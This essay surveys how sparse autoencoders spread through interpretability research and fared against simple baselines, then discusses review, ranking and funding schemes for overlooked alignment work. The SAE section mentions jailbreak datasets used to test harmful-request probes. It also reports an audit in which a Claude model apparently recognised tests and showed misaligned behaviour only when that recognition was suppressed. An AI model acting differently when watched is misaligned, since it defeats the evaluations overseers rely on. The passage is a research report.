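The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α. Without the penalty, an SAE could use hundreds of features to reconstruct the activations for every word, which would be no easier to understand than the original numbers.

Suppose x is two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct x exactly as 3A + 4B, whose coefficients add up to 7, or as 5C. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for 3A + 4B and 0.5 for 5C, so training favours the single feature. If the model's activations tend to point in C's direction on text about bridges, researchers can label C "bridges".

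The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate how active the feature is, since the loss in this example is lowest at 4.95C rather than 5C. Some later variants correct this.

In a real model, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responded almost only to apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Separate features responded to the apostrophes in words like "don't" and "they'll".

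### From a small project to a standard tool

The basic idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predates their popularity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2018 study that broke sentence representations into sparse, interpretable parts. An interim report on SAEs appeared on LessWrong in December 2022, and Cunningham's team published their paper in September 2023. The team's members worked at small organisations such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, or took part in the MATS training programme. Anthropic published its own SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, a few weeks after that paper.

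The early results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new text. They scored the feature by the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. On average, SAE features scored much higher than single activations or the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in the later layers of the model being studied and almost disappeared in the last one. Individual scores also varied widely, from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one layer.

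In May 2024 Anthropic reported interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. For about a day it let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. The demonstration was memorable and showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour, but it didn't show that an SAE was the best way to produce that effect, since a user could also tell a chatbot to keep mentioning the bridge.

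Other companies had also taken up the method. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. That June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a new variant. Researchers also released large sets of trained SAEs, including Gemma Scope for Google's open Gemma models and Llama Scope for one of Meta's, so newcomers could study SAEs without training their own. The website Neuronpedia described many of the features.

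New designs followed quickly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) includes a timeline of seven between 26 April and 19 December 2024.

No complete count of SAE papers seems to exist. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn that these figures don't show the field's growth, because they selected the studies and dated each by the version they cite, so that Cunningham's 2023 paper, for example, counts as 2024. The total also includes studies that compare SAEs unfavourably with other methods.

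Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that SAEs belong to, was still a small field in formal academic publishing in 2024. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications from that year, up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963. These figures probably leave out much of the work on SAEs, which often appeared as preprints and forum posts.

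### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in each of four settings, using two Gemma models. In the steering test, each method had to make a model's answers express a concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points separately for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. In the detection test, each method had to recognise text that contained the concept.

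| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means beat SAEs on both tests, even though it is a very simple method. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain the concept, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other.

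Several of the competing methods had an advantage over SAEs because they learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. But the choice of concepts favoured SAEs. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a list of SAE feature labels, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

Those labels were part of the problem because, as Wu and colleagues note, they tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. When the researchers used the examples to choose a better feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Counting words did almost as well at detection, which suggests that the AI-written test passages were easy to tell apart.

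### Probing in difficult conditions

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help with probing when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns. They tested this on 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced categories, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

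With plenty of balanced data, the researchers used held-out examples to choose the best of five standard methods for each dataset, then repeated the choice with SAE probes as an added option. SAE probes were chosen for 14 datasets, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or the categories were unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes on average.

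One feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64. The feature responded more to the English words than to the idea of a living room.

The study also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every word in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using only the last word beat the baselines in 2.2% of cases. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole passage and the baseline still used only the last word, then fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use the whole passage too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were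 discouraged when promising results repeatedly disappeared after they looked for a stronger baseline.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), and tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets with different jailbreaks. They predicted that SAE probes would generalize better to the other datasets.

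An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new examples, meaning it had a more than 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with around 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE also seemed to lose useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations rather than the originals, its score on the new examples fell by 0.048, to about 0.95.

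SAEs did help the team find a mistake in the data. One feature appeared to respond to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison. The fix also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate the value of SAEs. However, Kantamneni's team had shown that simpler methods could find similar mistakes.

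Smith and colleagues considered their own results disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. They reduced their work on SAEs because other teams had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. They also speculated that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. A year earlier, several of the same people had described SAEs as "an effective technique for unsupervised discovery of interpretable features", in Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

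### Were these the right tests?

The main defence of SAEs is that most of these tests involved concepts researchers had already chosen. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE needs no labels and so might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and find SAEs more compelling for discovery or when one set of features can help with many questions.

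Smith and colleagues partly agree, and still see promise in using SAEs to investigate unexplained failures and audit models for hidden problems. This matters for alignment because a model's most dangerous tendencies may be ones its developers haven't imagined. But discovering unknown problems is harder to score than detecting known ones. A fair test might give several teams a model with a planted flaw and let a randomly chosen half use SAEs.

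An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that interpretability can be useful without SAEs. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations and subtracted a direction linked to that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. According to the summary of *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

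Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also challenge the AxBench results directly. In *Steering LLMs?*, they report that SAEs can come close to LoRA on that benchmark if researchers use labelled data to select and label the features. This suggests that the original test understated what SAE features can do. But LoRA scored well below prompting in AxBench, and needing labelled data removes one of the main reasons to prefer an SAE.

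Researchers also don't know how often SAEs find a language model's real features, because they can check this only on artificial data whose true features are known. In one such test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). In another, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, one type of SAE recovered 98.4% when it could use 20 features at a time but 23.4% when it could use 50. The share recovered evidently depends on the settings, and nobody knows the right settings for a real language model.

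Newer designs have fixed some faults. One was feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for cities might not respond to "Paris" because a separate Paris feature already covers it. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in December 2024, had made substantial progress on this problem. But Kantamneni's team found no statistically significant improvement in probing from newer designs.

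By late 2025 DeepMind's team had adopted the pragmatic approach to interpretability described earlier. It now tries simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and more complex ones only if those fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, called probes a "really simple, really boring technique that actually work".

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard favours methods that beat a baseline over methods that help people understand the model. A method that explained a model's reasoning but classified text slightly worse than a probe would look like a failure. The objection is a fair warning about relying on one kind of test, but it is a weaker defence of SAEs specifically, since a good account of a model's concepts should help with at least some practical tasks.

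Research on SAEs has continued despite the negative results. The survey includes 11 studies from 2026 on speech or on models that handle images as well as text, compared with one from 2025. Some of this work may have started before the negative results appeared, so it is too early to tell how much those results changed what researchers do.

### Why did so many researchers adopt them?

Whether researchers were right to try SAEs in 2023 depends on what they knew when they started and what they were hoping for. The disappointing tests of 2025 don't by themselves show that they were wrong, because a risky project can be worthwhile even if it fails.

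DeepMind's team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it pursued SAEs because it thought they might provide a way to interpret any activation, which would have made much of the field's work easier. Given that potential benefit and the good early scores, a year of work by several teams seems a reasonable bet.

But the early evidence was weaker than it looked. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later experiments with SAEs trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, these SAEs received overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. A high average score therefore didn't prove that an SAE had found concepts the model had learned. Researchers could have run this comparison in 2023, but they didn't yet have one.

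Company prestige probably contributed too, although it is hard to say how much. In its account, DeepMind dates its slow progress from Anthropic's paper and doesn't mention that Cunningham's team had published a similar method a few weeks earlier. On LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, the link to Anthropic's paper has 287 karma and the interim report from 2022 has 149. But Anthropic's paper may have received more votes because its experiments were better. Anthropic's and Cunningham's papers came out so close together that we can't tell how the method would have spread without Anthropic.

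Some outsiders thought reputation mattered a great deal. In a comment on DeepMind's post, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed its dominance partly on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes a researcher who complained that a post about autoencoders had ignored earlier publications with many of the same findings. It also quotes someone who had asked people not yet in PhD programmes which area excited them most, and they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. These remarks show that the field was fashionable, but they don't establish that this was why people joined it.

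SAEs were also convenient to study because researchers could compare a new design with older ones by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and publish an improvement. DeepMind's team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress this way, because nobody knew how much a lower error helped with anything else. This reliance on a measure of unknown usefulness is the best evidence that work on SAEs went further than the results justified. Researchers produced seven new designs during 2024, but in early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they hadn't.

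The initial interest in SAEs therefore seems justified, but researchers later put more effort into refining them than the evidence of their usefulness supported. Convenience explains this later effort better than prestige does, since the people involved describe choosing the wrong measure of progress, not deferring to Anthropic. However, prestige may have influenced them without their noticing, and nobody has surveyed the many researchers who started working on SAEs without writing about their reasons.

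### What the comparisons added

Votes and citations could not have revealed the problem, because neither measures how well a method performs against its alternatives. An old post's karma doesn't fall when a probe outperforms an SAE. Kantamneni's paper even added to the citation counts of Cunningham's and Anthropic's papers, since it credits both with starting the field. Researchers can learn from a baseline test that a method that needs less compute would have done the same job.

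These tests took a long time to appear. The two negative studies that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of came out about a year after Anthropic's first paper, and AxBench about 15 months after it. Researchers had used linear probes to study neural networks since at least 2016, so a lack of baselines didn't cause the delay. One cause was probably that there were few public SAEs for capable models before 2024. But DeepMind's team could train its own, and it reports that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper it learned little about whether SAEs could achieve its main goal.

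The method's popularity also made the tests easier. Both AxBench and the probing study used SAEs that DeepMind had released. Two of the five researchers on the probing study, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped develop SAEs at DeepMind, and the project was part of Nanda's mentoring at MATS. Their involvement may also have made other researchers take the negative results more seriously. An agenda with five researchers and no public tools is much less likely to be tested this way, so it could stay small without anyone finding out whether it works.

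## Which review and ranking methods could give less visible work a fair reading?

An obscure alignment paper gets a fair reading when someone who understands the subject reads it and judges it by its contents. Blind review and random list orders partly help, but neither gives anyone a reason to open a forum post by an unknown author. Other methods change how forums count and display votes, or pay people to read work they might otherwise miss. No known trial has measured whether any of these methods helps less visible alignment research.

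### Hiding early votes

Readers who see that others liked a post may judge it more kindly. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive a fake upvote, a fake downvote, or neither. According to MIT News, a fake upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it. Comments given a fake upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

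Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Some people added downvotes of their own, but others upvoted the comment to correct a rating they thought unfair, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who had helped run the music experiments, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to vote positively in general.

At least part of the effect of a fake upvote came from changing people's opinions, rather than from attracting voters who were more generous to begin with. Taylor (2013), summarizing the study in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little sign of a different mix of voters. The same groups of users voted more positively than they otherwise would have.

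Fake upvotes raised ratings for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but had no detectable effect on comments about economics, IT or general news. An essay on AI timelines may be more like the politics comments and a proof more like the IT comments, but that is a guess.

Early votes probably matter more on a forum that ranks posts by karma than they did in the experiment. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that the news site did not sort comments by popularity. On LessWrong, an early downvote could do more damage because fewer readers would then see the post and correct its score.

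A forum could hide vote counts for a post's first day. The music experiments suggest that this would make success depend less on luck. The forum would also have to stop sorting by votes during that day, because a post's position would reveal its score. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research in economics and related fields, takes both steps in an optional view of its *Research candidates for evaluation*. The view lists papers newest first and hides each paper's existing scores until the visitor has rated it.

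Whether one day is long enough depends on the number of readers. Suppose 25 posts appear in a day and 500 people each open three at random. Each post then gets about 60 readers. If 20% of readers would upvote one post and 10% would upvote another, the less appealing post has about a 5% chance of finishing the day with more votes. With only 10 readers per post, the chance rises to 16%. Readers would also spend more of that day on poor posts without votes to guide them.

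### Voting again a year later

Reviewing posts long after publication can help show whether their ideas turned out to be useful, which a day of hidden votes can't do. Since 2019, LessWrong has held an annual Review, which begins in December and covers posts from the previous calendar year. Users nominate posts, review them and vote on which were most valuable. By then the posts are no longer news, and readers can ask whether anyone has built on them or found a serious mistake.

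Even waiting a year before review may be too short for alignment research. Posts about sparse autoencoders from autumn 2023 came up for review in December 2024, about a month before AxBench showed that the method performed poorly compared with simple alternatives.

The Review also depends on people having read a post when it first came out. In recent years a post has needed at least two nominating votes to advance. If each reader has a 1 in 200 chance of nominating a post, one with 2,000 readers is almost certain to get two nominations, but an equally good post with 100 readers has only a 9% chance.

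When the same people vote on posts again a year later, they can correct some of their earlier mistakes. They may decide that an exciting post they upvoted produced nothing of value, or give more credit to a dull one that proved useful. But they are unlikely to vote for a post they never opened, and they may remember a popular post better because other people kept linking to it.

*Karma Police* made a rough comparison between karma and a similar vote on the EA Forum, and found that they differed considerably. A comparison for LessWrong should use each post's karma from before the Review, since nomination brings an old post new readers and votes. Even then, a low correlation would show only that voters had changed their minds. Specialists who can't see the karma could check whether the voters had become more accurate by scoring a random sample of posts, including some that nobody nominated.

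### Choosing whose votes count

Some posts do badly because most voters can't judge them. EigenKarma, a prototype built by volunteers in the alignment community, is meant to solve this by giving each reader their own score for a post. When a reader upvotes someone's work, the vote counts as a small sign of trust in that person. Some of that trust passes to people whom that person has upvoted, and a smaller amount to the people they have upvoted in turn. Votes from people outside this network don't affect the reader's score, however many there are.

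This could reverse the result when an accessible post competes with a technical one. In the earlier example, 100 of a forum's 1,000 readers were specialists, and the accessible post won by 100 votes to 30. Specialists cast all 30 votes for the technical post. If they voted for the accessible post at the same rate as other readers, they cast about 10 of its votes. A reader who trusted only the specialists would see the technical post ranked first, by 30 votes to about 10.

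EigenKarma does less for unknown authors. One upvote from a trusted specialist could bring an unknown author's work to many of the right readers, but the specialist has to find it first. Critics of the prototype worried about this kind of gatekeeping and about groupthink, though one defender replied that people already separate into like-minded groups without such a system. Critics also raised a privacy problem, because someone could open a new account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts.

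EigenKarma's developers also suggested that grant-makers could start from a group of researchers they trust and see which applicants score highly, but the choice of group could largely decide the result. If interpretability researchers give 95% of their upvotes to one another, only 5% of their trust reaches anyone else at the first step, however good the work outside the group is. A few communities tried EigenKarma in 2023, but there seem to be no results on whether it led anyone to better work.

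### Looking for good posts that few people have read

A voting system can help a post only after someone has read it. A curator could look for overlooked work by drawing posts at random from authors with little karma and reading them with the names hidden. LessWrong's curators could then email the good ones to a large audience. Nobody seems to have tried this in alignment, but a rough calculation shows what it would require.

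Suppose a curator choosing posts to feature in an email takes 15 minutes to judge each one, and that 5% of posts by little-known authors are good enough, compared with 25% of popular posts. Finding a good post then takes an average of five hours among the little-known authors and one hour among the popular posts. Suppose also that a popular post would get 5,000 readers without the email and an obscure one 200, and that featuring either brings its total to 15,000. Each hour of the curator's time then adds 10,000 readers if spent on popular posts and about 3,000 if spent on obscure ones.

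A curator who wanted only to maximise readership would feature only popular posts. The argument for also sampling obscure posts is that their ideas may otherwise have no chance of attracting followers, while popular ideas will probably spread anyway.

Random sampling would also help estimate how much good work the votes miss. If a curator reads 100 of 2,000 low-karma posts and finds three excellent ones, the best estimate is that 60 of the 2,000 are excellent. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 170, but even that range is more informative than karma.

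The weakness of this method is that it depends on one person's taste. A curator who dislikes abstract mathematics will pass over posts on agent foundations even if the posts were drawn at random. Two curators could read the same sample independently to see how often they agree.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

A journal can get specialists to read a paper much more closely than a curator would. The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, was set up partly because preprints and forum posts often get no deep expert review unless they are already very popular. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are its managing editors, eight senior editors decide on papers, and seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, help with strategy.

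MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026) on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper to the journal. At about that time, the journal's home page listed four papers under review. One examines the limitations of more than 20 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, including debate and interpretability. Together, the four papers had 3 of the 9 reviewers they needed, and two had none.

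The Alignment Journal mainly wants theory. Under its published scope, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems, precise conceptual arguments and failed attempts at formalisation all qualify. Editors will normally reject benchmark papers, and interpretability papers that only report what researchers found in a model, without sending them to reviewers. This should help agendas such as agent foundations, which machine learning conferences serve poorly. But editors could reject a paper like AxBench because it is a benchmark, even though the journal asks for more negative results.

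One acceptance rule particularly suited to less visible work is that a paper must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A paper that is very useful to ten specialists can therefore qualify, even though it would tend to get less karma than a post that hundreds of people like a little.

The Alignment Journal plans to pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under its sample scale, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and twice that for an excellent review. Reviewers also get $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. The table applies the scale to a 20-page paper.

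| Payment | Standard review in 3 weeks | Excellent review in 2 weeks, with a reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base (100 + 20 × 20) | $500 | $500 |
| Quality | none | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Finishing the excellent review in one week would raise the total to $1,600. An excellent review of this paper earns as much extra as finishing five weeks early, so quality matters more than speed on this scale. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper, or 1.5% to 6% of what they think a typical American research paper costs to produce.

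Leaving out appendices could be a problem for mathematical papers, which often put their proofs there. A reviewer would get no extra base pay for checking 30 pages of proofs, although a careful check may be what an unknown theorist needs. The founders say they may set rules for a paper's "effective page length" and expect to revise the whole scale as they see how people respond.

Paying reviewers creates other difficulties. Editors might pay their friends more, and reviewers might suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let them give it to a charity instead.

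### Telling readers what reviewers thought

Each accepted paper will have a review summary, formerly called a reviewer abstract, that explains what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who would benefit from reading it. Reviewers are instructed to describe specific faults instead of giving an overall verdict, so that readers don't have to rely on anyone's reputation, including the author's.

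The Alignment Journal gives an example from an earlier project, a review of a paper by Abram Demski on when an AI agent would trust its own future decisions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the mathematics was dense, the theorems relied on strong assumptions and the proofs might disappoint anyone looking for new mathematics. He still recommended the paper to readers interested in how to evaluate theories of decision-making. Readers could not have learned about these limitations, or who might find the paper useful, from a karma score.

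Authors can ask for changes to the abstract and can withdraw the paper if the reviewers or editors refuse. Editors would not want to lose a paper they had already accepted, so they may press reviewers to soften a criticism. Rejected papers get no public abstract, so a good paper that is rejected because the reviewers misunderstood it will gain nothing from the process.

### What the earlier trials found

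The founders tried parts of this system at two conferences. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe the first, a 2024 meeting on alignment theory with about 120 participants. They took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers from it. They assigned reviewers at random from the people who had submitted papers, so many reviewed work outside their expertise. Random assignment prevents editors from giving favoured authors friendlier reviewers, but an unusual paper may go to someone who can't follow it.

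For the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. The average cost was about $850 per paper:

2.5 reviews × $300 + $100 = $850

The Alignment Journal reports that the first reviews arrived promptly, that reviewers responded more slowly after the conference, and that authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the abstracts. The organisers had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference gave reviewers a deadline, so the trial can't show whether the money made a difference. When the organisers reported these results, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. They also did not measure whether the abstracts brought more readers to little-known authors.

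### Will volunteers choose the famous papers?

The journal will publicly list papers that pass an editor's first check, and any researcher can offer to review one. Editors then decide whether the volunteer has the right expertise. This could help an obscure paper reach a specialist the editors had never heard of. *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer journal, already invites reports on its submissions in a similar way.

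However, the journal does not hide authors' names, and it requires a public preprint that shows them. The founders think hiding names is hopeless because reviewers can find preprints online and use language models to guess who wrote a paper. If volunteers respond to famous names as reviewers did in the finance experiment, well-known authors will find reviewers quickly, and editors will have to recruit most of the reviewers for everyone else. Well-known authors may also get kinder reviews, which the journal's design does not directly prevent.

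The Alignment Journal's founders argue that letting reviewers nominate themselves is probably less prone to bias than letting authors suggest them. They will also allow author suggestions, a common practice, but editors will typically invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the author. The journal is also testing language models that suggest reviewers. According to its plans for using AI, these models could find people with relevant expertise who have no citation or personal links to the field. The models may tend to suggest famous people, as they do with citations, but editors can easily ignore a poor suggestion.

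Because the list is public, people will see which papers were reviewed but never published. A visible rejection would probably hurt a newcomer more than a well-known researcher, so this could discourage some of the authors the journal most needs to attract. The founders report more positive than negative feedback on the idea.

### Could the journal create new favourites?

The Alignment Journal hopes to match the prestige of machine learning conferences, which would help it attract good authors and reviewers. If it succeeds, acceptance will make a paper more visible. That would be an improvement if editors judge papers more carefully than forum voters do, but it would also give a small group considerable influence over what people read.

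The Alignment Journal's senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who leads an agenda seeking mathematical guarantees for safe agents, and Daniel Murfet, who studies how neural networks learn using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. Papers on these subjects will have an editor who understands them, but an equally good paper from an agenda not represented on the board may not. The journal acknowledges that its editors' expertise influences its choice of topics, and expects the board to grow. Authors can appeal to the full board, and an adviser acting as ombudsman can hear complaints about editors.

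The journal keeps reviewers anonymous during review but, by default, names them if it accepts the paper. This rewards people for good reviews and makes it embarrassing to approve a bad paper. But reviewers get public credit only if the paper is accepted, which could encourage leniency. The founders also admit that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out.

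If a respected researcher signs the abstract of an unknown author's paper, readers may treat the signature as an endorsement, even though reviewers are told to avoid overall verdicts. Readers may have made a similar inference when prominent economists shared job candidates' work in neutral language. Such perceived endorsements could help newcomers a great deal, but they would also make a paper's reception depend partly on who happened to review it.

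The founders plan awards, such as a paper of the year, because they want a fairly modest standard for acceptance and need another way to identify the best papers. They concede that awards would then distribute most of the prestige through a process that is "less transparent and less appealable" than peer review. They hope the reviewer abstracts will help editors compare papers on their merits, and have asked researchers to suggest a better procedure.

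An award might help an unknown author more than a famous one, provided the editors are willing to choose unknown authors. When biomedical scientists received a prestigious appointment, citations to their earlier papers rose most for the less established scientists.

### Letting AI read everything

AI reviewers could give every paper at least one careful reading. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), King and Worthington compared AI reviews with those of well-paid human experts. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even though journal editors and authors had considered the human reviews unusually good.

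AI reviews are also cheap. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review for less than $1 per paper. At that price, reviewing every paper submitted to arXiv in September 2026 would cost at most about $40,000, which is what the journal expects to spend on human reviewers for 13 papers.

Respondents to the AAAI survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among those with the biggest differences. The AI was weaker at judging novelty and significance, which matter most when deciding what to read. The conference used a model from 2025, so current ones may do better.

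AI can also help human reviewers. At ICLR 2025, an AI system privately commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, pointing out vague criticisms and questions the paper had already answered. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, evaluators preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Hurried reviewers are probably most likely to misread unfamiliar approaches, so such feedback could be especially useful for small agendas.

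But AI reviewers may have their own status bias. King and Worthington cite earlier work warning that models can favour authors for their fame, seniority or institution. Removing names from the text would help, unless the model recognises the paper anyway. A single model would also apply the same biases to every paper in the field, whereas human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out because reviewers differ.

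Using AI to choose which papers people should read would be safer than letting it make the final judgement. One journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impression. A curator could use AI earlier, to choose which obscure posts to open. If this raised the share of good posts among those the curator reads from 5% to 25%, finding a good one would take an hour instead of five, no longer than it takes among popular posts.

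## Can funding keep less popular agendas going long enough to be tested?

A careful review can bring an obscure paper to the right readers, but the paper's author still needs a salary. An agenda with five researchers may end if two of them fail to win their next grants, before anyone finds out whether it works.

### What one early grant does

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main grants for young scientists in the Netherlands. The funder ranked applicants for its €250,000 early-career grant by review score, and everyone above a cut-off won. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won. If those just above it went on to have clearly better careers than those just below, the grant is the likely cause.

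Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money over the next eight years as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Their publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap. Winning may have impressed later reviewers, or given the winners more time to write the next proposal.

Roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants between narrow winners and narrow losers arose because the losers applied less often. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for a mid-career grant and 26% won one. Of the narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% won. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won, which would close 30% of the gap. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the losers and kept their own success rate, about 18%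 would have won, which would close 52%.

The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Later funding went to 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers, a difference that could be due to chance. An analysis of all applicants did find an advantage for earlier winners, mainly because they applied more often and not because reviewers favoured them. To remedy the effect at no cost, Bol's team suggests telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

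These studies followed individual scientists, not agendas, and none of the programmes was for alignment. But suppose two equally good agendas each have 20 applicants near the cut-off, and the better-known one wins 12 grants while the other wins 8. At the Dutch rates, applicants from the first would later win an average of 3.9 mid-career grants and those from the second 3.3, so the lead would shrink from 50% to about 20%. One lucky round has a lasting effect, but the lead will grow only if funders keep favouring the better-known agenda.

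### Who funds alignment research?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives best guesses for the largest sources of money. The table shows four of the funders it lists. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
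| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The figures cover all of AI safety, so alignment research gets less, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers. Coefficient Giving provided 82% of the four funders' total in 2025 and, based on expected giving, would provide 59% in 2026. The money is becoming less concentrated. By the formula used earlier for weighted votes, the four were equivalent to about 1.5 equally large funders in 2025 and would be equivalent to 2.4 in 2026.

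Different funders also often support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. If funders rely on one another's judgement, their decisions are less independent than the number of funders suggests.

### What funders ask for

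Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety proposals offered about $40 million across 21 named research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, according to the grants directory Granted AI. A list that long doesn't favour a single agenda, but someone whose work fits none of the 21 areas may not think of applying. The funder's technical safety team also approaches people and pitches them on important neglected work, as MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* explains. This can help an agenda that has no skilled fundraiser, but only if someone on the team has noticed it.

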